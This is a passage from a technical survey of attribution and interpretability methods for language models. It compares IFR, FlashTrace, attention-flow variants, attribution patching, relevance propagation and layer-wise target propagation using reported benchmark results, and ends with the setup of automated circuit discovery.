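| Retrieval, two values for one key | Recovery | 0.575 | 0.556 |
| Retrieval, two keys | MAS (lower is better) | 0.140 | 0.163 |
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | RISE (lower is better) | 0.074 | 0.033 |
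| MATH, competition problems | RISE | 0.354 | 0.348 |
| MATH with Llama-3.1-8B | RISE | 0.435 | 0.391 |

The gains are largest on variable tracking, where the answer depends on a chain of statements. IFR already does well on retrieval, where the model has to find sentences such as "The special magic number for X is Y" in a collection of essays. IFR had a better MAS than FlashTrace in all four retrieval settings with two or four items to find, while FlashTrace did better with eight. IFR's good results on retrieval seem reasonable, since a model can copy such numbers straight from the prompt and there is little reasoning to trace.

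On MATH with Qwen-3 8B, MAS improved from 0.490 to 0.446, but the RISE difference of 0.006 is probably too small to matter. Most of a short maths problem is relevant to its solution, so ranking its parts more accurately may make little difference. The gain was larger with Llama-3.1-8B. That model's average RISE on the RULER tasks also improved, from 0.206 to 0.171.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from the recursion. Pan and colleagues varied the number of hops on MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions. RISE was 0.127 with no hops, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three, while MAS went from 0.209 to 0.205 and back to 0.209. They describe the first hop as a significant improvement, but it barely changed either score. IFR scored 0.146 on the same questions, so nearly all of FlashTrace's advantage there came from summing over the answer. They don't report results by number of hops for variable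 tracking, where recursion is more likely to matter.

Pan and colleagues also ran an exhaustive version that applies IFR to every reasoning token separately and follows the credit from token to token. On MorehopQA, it had a RISE of 0.116 (lower is better) and took 11.2 seconds, compared with 0.128 and 0.72 seconds for FlashTrace. They say FlashTrace matches the exhaustive version, but on these figures its RISE is about 10% worse. The exhaustive version's RISE was 0.030 better than ordinary IFR's, so recursion probably can help, and merging the reasoning into one vector may lose much of the benefit. This reading is tentative because the test used only 100 questions and the results have no error bars.

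Explaining only the last token of an answer, as a single IFR route would, did badly on HotpotQA. Recovery fell from 0.384 to 0.161 and RISE increased from 0.033 to 0.214. When an answer has several tokens, it is therefore better to combine the IFR results for all of them.

The main retrieval and tracking tests used contexts of 1,024 tokens, which is short by current standards. On HotpotQA at 4,096 tokens, this time including questions the model got wrong, FlashTrace still did better than IFR, with a RISE of 0.025 against 0.040 (lower is better). Pan and colleagues also found that FlashTrace does worst when many tokens each supply a little of the evidence, and that it sometimes gives formatting tokens too much credit.

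### Other graphs

FlashTrace keeps IFR's score, but several other methods build their graphs from different quantities. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduced CAGE, which treats sentences as nodes. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced FlowTracer, which was developed to decide which tokens should count most when a model is trained on its own reasoning. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) and *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) both start from Abnar and Zuidema's attention graph.

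| Method | Nodes | Edge weight | How it combines paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE | Sentences | Score from any attribution method, with negative values set to zero | Adds up all paths |
| FlowTracer | Tokens | Attention, averaged over heads and the middle third of the layers | Adds up all paths that reach the answer |
| Generalised attention flow | Tokens in each layer | Attention, its gradient, or the product of the two | Maximum flow |
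| RIFT | Tokens in each layer | Attention averaged over heads, then averaged with the identity matrix | Takes the best single path |

CAGE is the method closest to FlashTrace's recursive step. It scores how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, then divides each generated sentence's scores by their total so that they add up to one. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the total influence along all paths is $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$, which equals $A(I-A)^{-1}$. For example, if the answer's shares are 0.2 for the prompt and 0.8 for a reasoning sentence that depends only on the prompt, the prompt's total influence on the answer is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.

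CAGE always traces all the credit back to the prompt, so it loses none, unlike a single hop of FlashTrace. But this means CAGE attributes a reasoning sentence entirely to the prompt even when the sentence states a fact the model learned in training.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each base method, they compared direct credit alone with credit passed along the graph to isolate the effect of the recursion. On arithmetic problems padded with the words "Unrelated sentence.", they measured the fraction of real sentences that received roughly an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, in one case from 0.191 to 0.442. It also did better in every deletion test, by 16% on average on the arithmetic problems. The padding makes the coverage test easier than finding relevant text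 in a real document, but CAGE's advantage in the deletion tests also held on MorehopQA.

The five base methods did not include IFR, but Pan and colleagues' exhaustive rollout essentially applies the same idea to IFR's scores, one token at a time. It also improved on direct credit.

FlowTracer starts from raw attention and corrects for paths that don't reach the answer. For each token $i$, it computes $h(i)$, the total influence that reaches the answer along all paths, and multiplies each attention weight $W_{ik}$ by $h(k)/h(i)$. Suppose two later tokens attend to token $i$ with weights 0.3 and 0.1, and their values of $h$ are 0.2 and 0.6. Then $h(i)$ is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, and each later token carries half of token $i$'s influence. The token with the lower attention weight carries as much as the other because more of what passes through it reaches the answer.

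Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Base solve school maths problems again with attention to 20% of the tokens blocked. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the tokens with the most information flow, 29.5% when they blocked random tokens and 14.9% when they blocked those with the least. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 43.4% on five maths benchmarks after training that gave extra weight to high-flow tokens, compared with 39.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

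The tokens that FlowTracer selects matter, but they are often punctuation marks, line breaks and repeated variable names. Dong and colleagues think the model gathers information at these tokens and passes it on. Some of them might instead be attention sinks, which a model can also depend on. The blocking test can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't show what information the tokens carried.

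### One path or all of them

A maximum flow problem can have several solutions that give tokens different amounts of credit. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.3 towards the answer, but both have to use the same final edge, which also has a capacity of 0.3. Any split between them is a maximum flow, so either token could get all the credit. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty term that makes the solution unique and prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a joint result fairly among its contributors. One version of their method did better than existing ones in most of their tests, but the tests used models that classify text, not models that generate it.

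In text generators, adding up paths favours early tokens, as Abnar and Zuidema expected. Jin and colleagues show that in a 28-layer model, information can reach the last position by 28 routes from the token just before it, and by about 3 × 10²⁷ routes from a token 100 positions back. The total can therefore favour the earlier token even if each route is very weak. In 383 of their 384 prompts with Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tested tokens exactly from first to last.

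RIFT avoids this by scoring only the best path. It treats each edge as a resistor whose resistance is one divided by the edge weight, and adds up the resistances along the path. The score is one divided by that total, so a single weak edge is enough to make a path score poorly. For example, two edges with weights 0.5 and 0.2 have a total resistance of 2 + 5 = 7, which gives a score of 1/7.

Jin and colleagues replaced words in 576 prompts and measured how much the answer changed. RIFT's scores had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 with these effects, at least 0.23 higher than rollout's in every set of prompts. This is a strong result, because the effects of two different random replacements of the same word correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. Jin and colleagues chose the comparison before they collected the data, which makes it more convincing than most in this area.

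They did not test IFR, but two of their results are relevant to it. Taking the length of the copied vectors into account, as Kobayashi and colleagues recommended, didn't improve RIFT and made it slightly worse on natural text, which is mild evidence against the idea that vectors are always a better guide than attention weights. Ranking words by multiplying IFR's importances along every path and adding up the results could reintroduce the bias towards early tokens.

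RIFT may not carry over to long chains of reasoning. The prompts had at most 307 tokens, the largest model had 4 billion parameters, and every answer was a single token. In 94% to 100% of prompts, the best path from the word containing the answer went directly to the last position, so the tests rarely required tracing information through intermediate positions.

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for vision-language models that reason about an image. Its method, VTRACE, measures how well each token's vector lines up with what attention added at a later position, then adds up all paths as CAGE does. In one example, the part of the image with an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct credit, 51st along the strongest path and 2nd over all paths. Both findings could be right, since one path may be enough when a model copies a word,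 while evidence that appears in many reasoning tokens needs a method that adds up its contributions.

Yuan and colleagues also compared the methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, which tests IFR's score there but not its routes. When they removed image and text tokens together on MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, RISE (lower is better) was 0.283 for IFR, 0.279 for FlowTracer, 0.274 for AttnLRP, 0.241 for FlashTrace and 0.187 for VTRACE. When they removed only image tokens, IFR and FlashTrace were nearly equal, at 0.345 and 0.341.

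IFR tended to rank text tokens far above image tokens. In one case the model correctly counted two dogs, but none of IFR's ten highest-scoring tokens came from the image.

### Conversations and reasoning steps

The same loss of credit occurs when a model acts as an agent over many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that promised a refund under a customer's insurance. The promise rested on the customer's health reason and an insurance record from much earlier, but direct attribution pointed to the message confirming the cancellation, which didn't mention insurance.

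One method finds the most relevant earlier turns, then finds the turns most relevant to those, and repeats this until it reaches messages from the user. It raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94% across four open models, using attention and other existing scores as edge weights.

This test shows where the content of a claim came from, which is not quite the same as what the model used. Language models wrote the reference answers, with some human checking. For one of the two datasets, an open model read conversations that GPT-4.1 had produced, so the open model's attention weights couldn't show what happened inside GPT-4.1. That may be good enough for auditing a transcript.

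Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, group tokens into reasoning steps. Their Step-Saliency maps combine attention with its gradient to show how much each step depends on earlier ones. They found that in several reasoning models, the lower layers often concentrated on the current step and barely used earlier text. In the upper layers, the influence of the reasoning faded, and the final summary depended increasingly on itself and the last few steps.

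Adjusting the lower layers' attention and carrying information from earlier steps forward in the upper layers improved accuracy on maths, science and coding tasks without retraining. This is useful evidence that the maps identify something that can be changed to improve the models, though strengthening the influence of earlier context in general might help even if the maps were wrong about particular steps.

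## Attribution methods aimed at the output

IFR measures how much of a vector each term makes up, so its scores don't depend on the choice of output token. Other attribution methods start from a chosen logit and measure what raised or lowered it. Many of them need little more compute than IFR, and researchers have run several on the same models and prompts.

### Contents of a vector and effects on a logit

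In the earlier example, the vector $(4, 3)$ was the sum of the old residual vector $(4, 1)$, a head's term from "Mary", $(1, 2)$, and its term from "store", $(-1, 0)$. Suppose this is the model's final vector, normalisation changes nothing, and the vocabulary has only two tokens. Token A's column in the unembedding is $(1, 0)$ and token B's is $(0, 1)$, so A gets a logit of 4 and B gets 3. The dot product of a term with a token's column is the amount the term added to that token's logit. The dot product of a term with the difference between the columns, $(1, -1)$, is the amount the term added to A's lead over B.

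| Term | IFR importance | Effect on B's logit, direction (0, 1) | Effect on A's lead over B, direction (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old residual vector | 0.625 | 1 | 3 |
| "Mary" | 0.375 | 2 | −1 |
| "store" | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The old residual vector has the highest importance, but "Mary" raised B's logit twice as much. "Mary" and "store" each cut A's lead over B by 1, so they mattered equally to the choice between the two, even though IFR leaves "store" out of the route.

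Chen and colleagues measured the same limitation in GPT-2 small. On prompts with three different names, they compared the credit one name received for predicting itself with the credit it received for predicting another name. IFR gave it 7.2% of the positive credit in both cases. AttnLRP, which passes credit back from a chosen logit, gave it 54.5% for predicting itself and −4.3% for predicting the other name.

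The choice of target can greatly affect the results of these methods. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single raw logit can consist mostly of a meaningless offset, typically around −100 in GPT-2 small. When Chen and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain the raw logit, its token ranking passed their test on only 6% of sentences. After they subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary, it passed on 99%. Using the difference between two logits as the target also avoids the problem, because the offset cancels.

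### Direct contributions

Direct logit attribution applies the dot product from the example to a real model. If $c$ is a component's output at the last position, $\sigma$ the frozen scale of the final normalisation, $\gamma$ its gain, and $u$ the target direction, the component's score is

$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{\gamma\odot c}{\sigma}\cdot u$$

Direct logit attribution takes one forward pass and one dot product per component. The scores keep their sign and add up to the logit, apart from constants, but they include only what each component writes directly to the output. Suppose a later FFN adds the first coordinate of $(4, 3)$ to the second, which makes the final vector $(4, 7)$ and raises B's logit to 7. Direct logit attribution gives the FFN 4 and the three original terms 1, 2 and 0. If we hold the FFN's operation fixed and trace its contribution back to the three terms, they get 5, 3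 and −1. The direct score of 0 for "store" therefore leaves out that it lowers B's logit by 1 through the FFN.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, extended direct logit attribution to the input tokens. This was a year before Ferrando and Voita published IFR. Their method, ALTI-Logit, first splits what each layer's attention added to the logit by source position. It then uses ALTI to estimate how much of the vector at that position came from each input token:

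$$\Delta\text{logit}_{w\leftarrow s} = \sum_l\sum_j \big(T_j^{l}\cdot U_w\big)\,m_{j,s}^{l-1}$$

$T_j^l$ is the vector that layer $l$ copies from position $j$ to the last position, $U_w$ is the unembedding column for token $w$, and $m_{j,s}^{l-1}$ is the share of position $j$'s vector that ALTI traces to input token $s$. In the paper's example, one position adds 10 to a logit and another adds 4. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so its contribution to the logit is 5 + 1 = 6.

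ALTI-Logit needs one forward pass, plus the arithmetic for ALTI. To explain why a model scored one word above another, users can subtract one word's scores from the other's. For "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gave "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have", and ALTI-Logit attributed the difference mainly to "report", the noun the verb must agree with. The gradient and deletion methods in the same comparison pointed to other words.

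Ferrando and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on grammar and IOI sentences with six models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. ALTI-Logit and a simpler version without the ALTI step ranked the relevant word higher than gradient and deletion methods did. The ALTI step helped most when the word was far from the prediction. The comparison measures agreement with grammar, which the model may not follow. Results from GPT-2 XL give some support for assuming that it does, because the relevant words favoured the right answer less when the model made a mistake.

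Only the top step of ALTI-Logit is aimed at the output. Below that, ALTI splits each vector according to what it contains, as IFR does, whether or not the next layer used those contents for the chosen word. The method also doesn't trace the FFNs' contributions back to input tokens.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching includes indirect effects, but each component needs its own run. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects from gradients. If $M$ is the score to explain, such as a logit difference, $a$ is a component's activation, and $\delta$ is the difference between its value on the counterfactual input and $a$, then

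$$\underbrace{M(a+\delta)-M(a)}_{\text{activation patching}} \approx \underbrace{\nabla_a M\cdot\delta}_{\text{attribution patching}}$$

A forward pass on each of the two prompts gives $\delta$ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. The method therefore needs only three passes, however many heads and neurons the model has. Input × gradient, a common way to score tokens, is the same kind of approximation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes it as a local gradient multiplied by the difference between a baseline and the actual input.

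Syed, Rager and Conmy extended the method from components to connections. Their version is edge attribution patching (EAP). Since a later component reads a sum of earlier outputs, changing what it reads from component $u$ changes its input by $\delta_u$. The score for the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$\text{EAP}(u\to v) = \delta_u\cdot\nabla_{\text{input of }v}\,M$$

EAP scores all the edges with the same three passes. An EAP edge can run directly from a head in layer 2 to one in layer 9, while IFR follows the residual stream through the layers between them. EAP's scores can be negative. As in activation patching, a connection that carries the same vector on both prompts gets a score of zero.

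EAP-IG, from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, replaces the gradient at a single point with an average. It moves the input embeddings in $m$ steps from one prompt to the other and runs the model forward and backward at each step:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u\to v) = \delta_u\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{\text{input of }v}\,M\Big|_{\text{step }k}$$

With five steps, this takes about five times as long as EAP. Moving all the embeddings at once lets every edge share the same runs, but the gradients then don't come from a path on which only one component changes. The result still only approximates patching a single edge, and more steps won't make it exact.

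### Where gradient estimates go wrong

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but patching often makes a large one. Suppose $M$ depends on a single number $a$ through $\log(1+e^a)$, which is almost flat when $a$ is well below zero, and patching changes $a$ from −6 to 2.

| Estimate | Result | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.02 | 1 |
| With a second-order correction | 0.10 | 2 |
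| Gradient averaged over four points on the path | 2.11 | 4 |
| Second-order correction in four steps | 2.03 | 8 |
| Actual change | 2.12 | None, one extra forward pass |

Attribution patching misses nearly the whole effect because the function is flat where the method takes the gradient. The same can happen in attention when a head puts almost all its attention on one token. A tiny change to the head's pre-softmax scores then has almost no effect, while a large change could shift its attention to other tokens. A component may also raise the answer's logit along one path and lower it along another. When these effects cancel, a small error in estimating either one can be large relative to the total.

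AtP*, by Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, addresses both problems. It recomputes the attention weights exactly when it estimates the effects of changing a head's queries or keys. It also repeats the backward pass several times, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, to detect effects that normally cancel. The number of backward passes therefore grows with the number of layers, but the method still takes much less compute than patching every component.

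Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that fixes to individual operations leave out most of the error. In three models, the curvature of the whole network's response to a patch was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the patched neuron, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). They therefore add the second-order term for the whole network, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$:

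$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

A second backward pass gives $H\delta$ directly, without building $H$. Unlike the gradients, this correction needs a separate calculation for each component. When $\delta$ is large, the method divides it into steps and corrects each one.

The table gives the average error for the five heads or other components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of those effects.

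| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works very well for IOI in Llama-3.1-8B but does little for facts in either large model. One correction can also make the estimate much worse, as in Pythia-410M. It is surprising that the errors on facts persist, since enough small steps should in principle converge on the true effect of a patch. Averaging the gradient over ten points did no better for facts in Gemma-2-2B, where the error was 40.6%. Either the model's response changes abruptly along the path, or the comparison differs from the patch in some other way. For the factual prompts, Zhang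 and Wang replaced one word with a random token, which may produce unusually large changes.

A single correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task on the larger models, while they estimated that averaging gradients separately for each head would take about 25 GPU-days. Their workflow first runs attribution patching on every component, then corrects only those whose second-order term is large relative to the original estimate. In GPT-2 small, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. One of the heads that detect repeated names in IOI ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The second-order check flagged this head, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

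Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error in a GPT-2 test, and that a component's error tended to recur across prompts for the same task. They patched a small sample of components, adjusted the other estimates by the median error, and used the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to measure the components with the largest estimates. For average effects over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error by 75% to 79%. They applied the single-prompt method to models with up to 32 billion parameters, so attribution patching and some direct checks on it are practical at that size.

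Second derivatives also appear in a method for scoring input tokens. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score token $i$ as

$$\text{Attr}_i = F_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$F_i$ is the token's share of the attention flow into the target position, with each contribution weighted by the length of the copied vector. $S_i$ estimates how strongly the answer's log-probability curves as the token's embedding changes. $I_i$ is the change in the model's output distribution when the token is masked, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. HETA requires one masked run per token and several second-order calculations, so it takes much more compute than IFR on a long prompt.

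The HETA paper motivates the second derivatives with the function in the example above, but the second derivative is almost zero there too, and correcting for it raises the estimate only from 0.02 to 0.10. The masking term is more likely to detect such an effect. HETA also multiplies by attention flow, so it can't give much credit to a token that the flow misses, however much masking that token changes the output.

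Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on 2,000 passages that joined an irrelevant story to a science text containing the answer to a question. The score is the share of credit on the relevant words minus the share on the story. On a Llama model, they report 5.10 for HETA and 3.78 for the next-best method. If the shares add up to 1, as they define them, the difference can't exceed 1, so it isn't clear what these numbers measure. They did not include IFR in the comparison.

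### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the chosen logit as a total amount of credit, called relevance, and divides it at each step back through the network. For a sum, each input gets credit in proportion to what it supplied. If a neuron has relevance 10 and its input is 4 + 1, the two parts get 8 and 2. In general, if $z_{ij}$ is what input $i$ supplied to output $j$,

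$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Transformers also contain operations that aren't sums. AttnLRP, by Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, divides credit equally when two quantities are multiplied, such as an attention weight and the vector it applies to. It uses a linear approximation to the function that produces the attention weights, so credit can reach the tokens that affected where a head attended. IFR can't assign this credit because it treats the attention weights as constants, as does an LRP variant called CP-LRP.

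The method needs one forward and one backward pass and no counterfactual. LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution*, a guide to the library that implements AttnLRP, explains that the software runs a normal backward pass with relevance scores in place of gradients. Users can therefore read the relevance of the residual stream at any layer.

Relevance patching (RelP), by Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, combines these rules with attribution patching. It keeps the difference $\delta$ between the two prompts but replaces the gradient with the coefficient $\rho$ that relevance propagation gives the component:

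$$\text{RelP} = \rho\cdot\delta$$

This requires two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. The rules that replace local gradients are meant to avoid their misleading results, but these rules are also approximations. Dividing a product equally, for example, is a choice that doesn't follow from the model's equations.

### Decomposing forwards or backwards

DePass, by Hong, Jiang and colleagues, does not use gradients. It splits the residual stream into one part for each token or component of interest and runs each part through the network separately, holding the attention weights and FFN activations at their original values. It then multiplies each resulting part by the target direction. The resulting scores include indirect effects and require no counterfactual. A model with many components has too many parts to process at once, so DePass needs $M/B$ forward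 passes, rounded up, to process $M$ parts in batches of $B$.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, reverse the direction to remove that cost. ICML listed the method under its earlier name, *Dual Path Attribution*. Once its attention weights and activations are fixed, the network between a component and the output is a linear map $A$. For a component's vector $x$ and a target direction $t$, two calculations give the same score:

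$$(xA)\,t = x\,(A\,t)$$

The left side carries each $x$ forward, as DePass does. Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) uses the right side. It carries $t$ backward once, and each component then needs only a dot product. In the two-token example, the later FFN added the first coordinate to the second. Carrying B's direction back through that FFN changes it from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$. Its dot products with the three terms are then 5, 3 and −1, the same values we got by tracing the FFN's contribution.

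At each layer, LTP adds the part of the target that passes through each block to the part that bypasses it:

$$t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = t^{(l+1)} + g_{\text{FFN}}\big(t^{(l+1)}\big), \qquad t^{(l)} = t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + g_{\text{att}}\big(t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

In a gated FFN, each neuron's activation is a product of two numbers. LTP traces the target through each number while holding the other fixed, and gives each path a weight of one half. If the product is 3 × 2, each path accounts for 6, so halving both keeps the total at 6. In attention, half of the weight goes to the copied vectors and a quarter each to the queries and keys that determine the attention weights. LTP uses the same linear approximation as AttnLRP for attention, so its scores don't add up exactly to the logit.

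These proportions affect the results. Scores for input tokens were usually best with 50% to 70% of the weight on the paths that carry content, while those for heads and neurons were best with about 20%. Jantsch and colleagues used 50% for both. They point out that LTP misses components that help an answer only by lowering competing logits, and that mixture-of-experts models and Mamba would need new rules.

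| Method | Needs a counterfactual | Passes for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| IFR, direct logit attribution, ALTI-Logit | No | 1 forward |
| Attribution patching, EAP, RelP | Yes | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG with $m$ steps | Yes | About $m$ forward and $m$ backward |
| AttnLRP, LTP | No | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DePass | No | $M/B$ forward |

On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, LTP took 129 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 5,371 for activation patching and 5,452 for DePass. On short factual prompts, LTP took 5 seconds and the other two took 15 each. All three had similar peak memory use. Jantsch and colleagues don't report times for IFR, but it should also be fast because it has no backward pass.

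### IFR in the LTP experiments

Jantsch and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons of IFR with output-directed methods on several modern models. They ranked the input tokens with each method, then measured the probability of the correct answer after setting some of the token embeddings to zero. Zeroing the top-ranked tokens gives the disruption score, for which lower is better, and zeroing all the other tokens gives the recovery score. Both scores are averaged over different numbers of tokens, and the total score is recovery minus disruption.

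They used factual statements from Known 1000 that the model completed correctly, SQuAD questions with answers of one or two words, and 1,000 short IMDb film reviews. In the last two sets, they masked only the passage or review. The totals for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Average attention from the last token | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
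| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| IFR | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

IFR did worse than a random ranking on two of the three datasets and was far behind LTP on all of them. The gap can't be entirely due to LTP being aimed at the output, because average attention, like IFR, doesn't take the answer into account, yet it nearly matched LTP on SQuAD.

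The Known 1000 results were similar for other models:

| Model | Random | Rollout | IFR | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 7.88 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 18.23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.12 | −3.46 | −4.52 | 15.83 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7.47 | 0.72 | −2.46 | 28.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.71 | 0.67 | −5.54 | 36.07 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.79 | −8.33 | 7.86 | 31.03 |

Qwen2.5-32B is slightly larger than the models Tufanov and colleagues tested their tool on, and seems to be the largest model with published IFR scores. On that model, IFR came closest to the random ranking but didn't beat it. IFR did beat random on SQuAD in Qwen3-4B (22.72 against 1.11) and Mistral-7B (20.22 against 0.05). The SQuAD result for Llama-2-7B-Chat contains an error. The paper lists IFR's total as 2.65, but its recovery of 26.29 minus its disruption of 12.62 is 13.67.

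They then ranked all attention heads and FFN neurons together and removed or restored them in that order. Totals can exceed 100 because leaving out components that oppose the answer can raise its probability above the original.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, facts | Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | Qwen2.5-32B, facts | Qwen2.5-32B, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 7.78 | 5.69 | 4.96 | 3.23 |
| Vector length | 67.19 | 65.01 | 67.75 | 65.44 |
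| Attribution patching | 81.39 | 84.39 | 51.69 | 54.06 |
| IFR | 34.40 | 29.13 | 30.91 | 27.42 |
| LTP | 123.50 | 86.87 | 187.56 | 126.85 |

IFR clearly beats random here, but almost entirely on disruption. For facts in Qwen2.5-32B, its disruption was 0.38 against 22.59 for random, while its recovery was 31.29 against 27.55. On IOI, its recovery was no better than random (27.56 against 27.68). So the components it ranked highest were necessary for the prediction but not sufficient. LTP wasn't always the best method. In Llama-3.1-8B, ranking heads by activation size gave 92.92 on IOI, and in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching beat LTP on both tasks.

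### What the IFR baseline may have measured

These results are hard to interpret without knowing how Jantsch and colleagues implemented IFR. They say they wrote the baselines in PyTorch, but they give no threshold for IFR and don't explain how they turned its graph into a ranking of tokens. IFR as Ferrando and Voita describe it doesn't produce such a ranking, and different ways of combining the importances can produce very different rankings.

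They may have multiplied importances along every path and added up the results, as rollout does with attention weights. On Known 1000, IFR's totals are close to rollout's in three of the six models (GPT-2 Large, Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B-Chat), and both methods do worse than random in all six. A score that favours early tokens could produce this pattern if the later words of a factual prompt, such as "is located in", are essential for the answer. The other three models fit less well, since IFR scored 6 to 7 points lower than rollout in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and 16 points higher in Qwen2.5-32B.

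The component ranking also goes beyond IFR as published, which treats an FFN as a single term. Llama-3.1-8B has about 14,000 neurons in each FFN, and most add a very small vector to a much larger sum. If the direction of such a vector is unrelated to the sum, removing it is about as likely to lengthen the sum as to shorten it. IFR gives a neuron zero whenever removing its vector lengthens the sum, so thousands of neurons could tie at zero and be ordered arbitrarily. This might explain why plain vector length did much better than IFR at recovery.

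Chen and colleagues got a very different result with their own implementation of IFR. They took 300 sentences of 8 to 45 tokens for which GPT-2 small confidently predicted a content word. They zeroed the input tokens from most to least relevant, and again from least to most relevant. The score is the average difference in the predicted word's probability between the two orders, so higher is better.

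| Method | Score | Sentences with a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.085 | 100% |
| IFR | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random ranking | −0.001 | 49% |

IFR beat both relevance methods and almost equalled the best method. This result disagrees with the masking test on GPT-2 Large, where IFR scored 0.59 and random scored 7.88. The two tests are similar, so differences in implementation seem a likely reason, though differences in prompts and model sizes could also account for some of the disagreement.

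Zeroing tokens may be unfair to IFR in both experiments, because it changes the attention weights that IFR holds fixed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes a test that would be closer to what IFR measures, because it keeps the original attention weights, so the output changes mainly because of the content the masked tokens carried. On the other hand, both experiments cover only the correct or predicted answer, not why the model ranked it above a particular alternative, which is where IFR's lack of a target should matter most.

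## Circuit discovery and feature graphs

Attribution scores rank a model's components but don't show which ones are enough to produce an answer. Circuit discovery looks for a small subgraph that can perform a whole task by itself, and tests it by disabling the rest of the model. This can give stronger evidence than an IFR route, but the user has to supply more than a prompt.

### What a search needs

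*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers had been finding circuits by hand. Researchers collected prompts that show a behaviour, chose a metric for it, wrote counterfactual prompts, and then patched components and connections one at a time. For the greater-than task, the metric is the total probability of the correct year endings minus that of the wrong ones, and the first year in each counterfactual prompt ends in 01.

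Most automated searches try to solve some version of this problem:

$$\min_{C}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_G\,\|\,p_C)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 1-\frac{|C|}{|G|}\ge c$$

$G$ is the full set of edges, $C$ is the circuit, $p_G$ and $p_C$ are their predictions, and $c$ is the share of edges the circuit must leave out. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they agree. Running the circuit means setting every edge outside it to its value on the counterfactual prompt. This objective compares the circuit with the full model, so it doesn't require correct answers.

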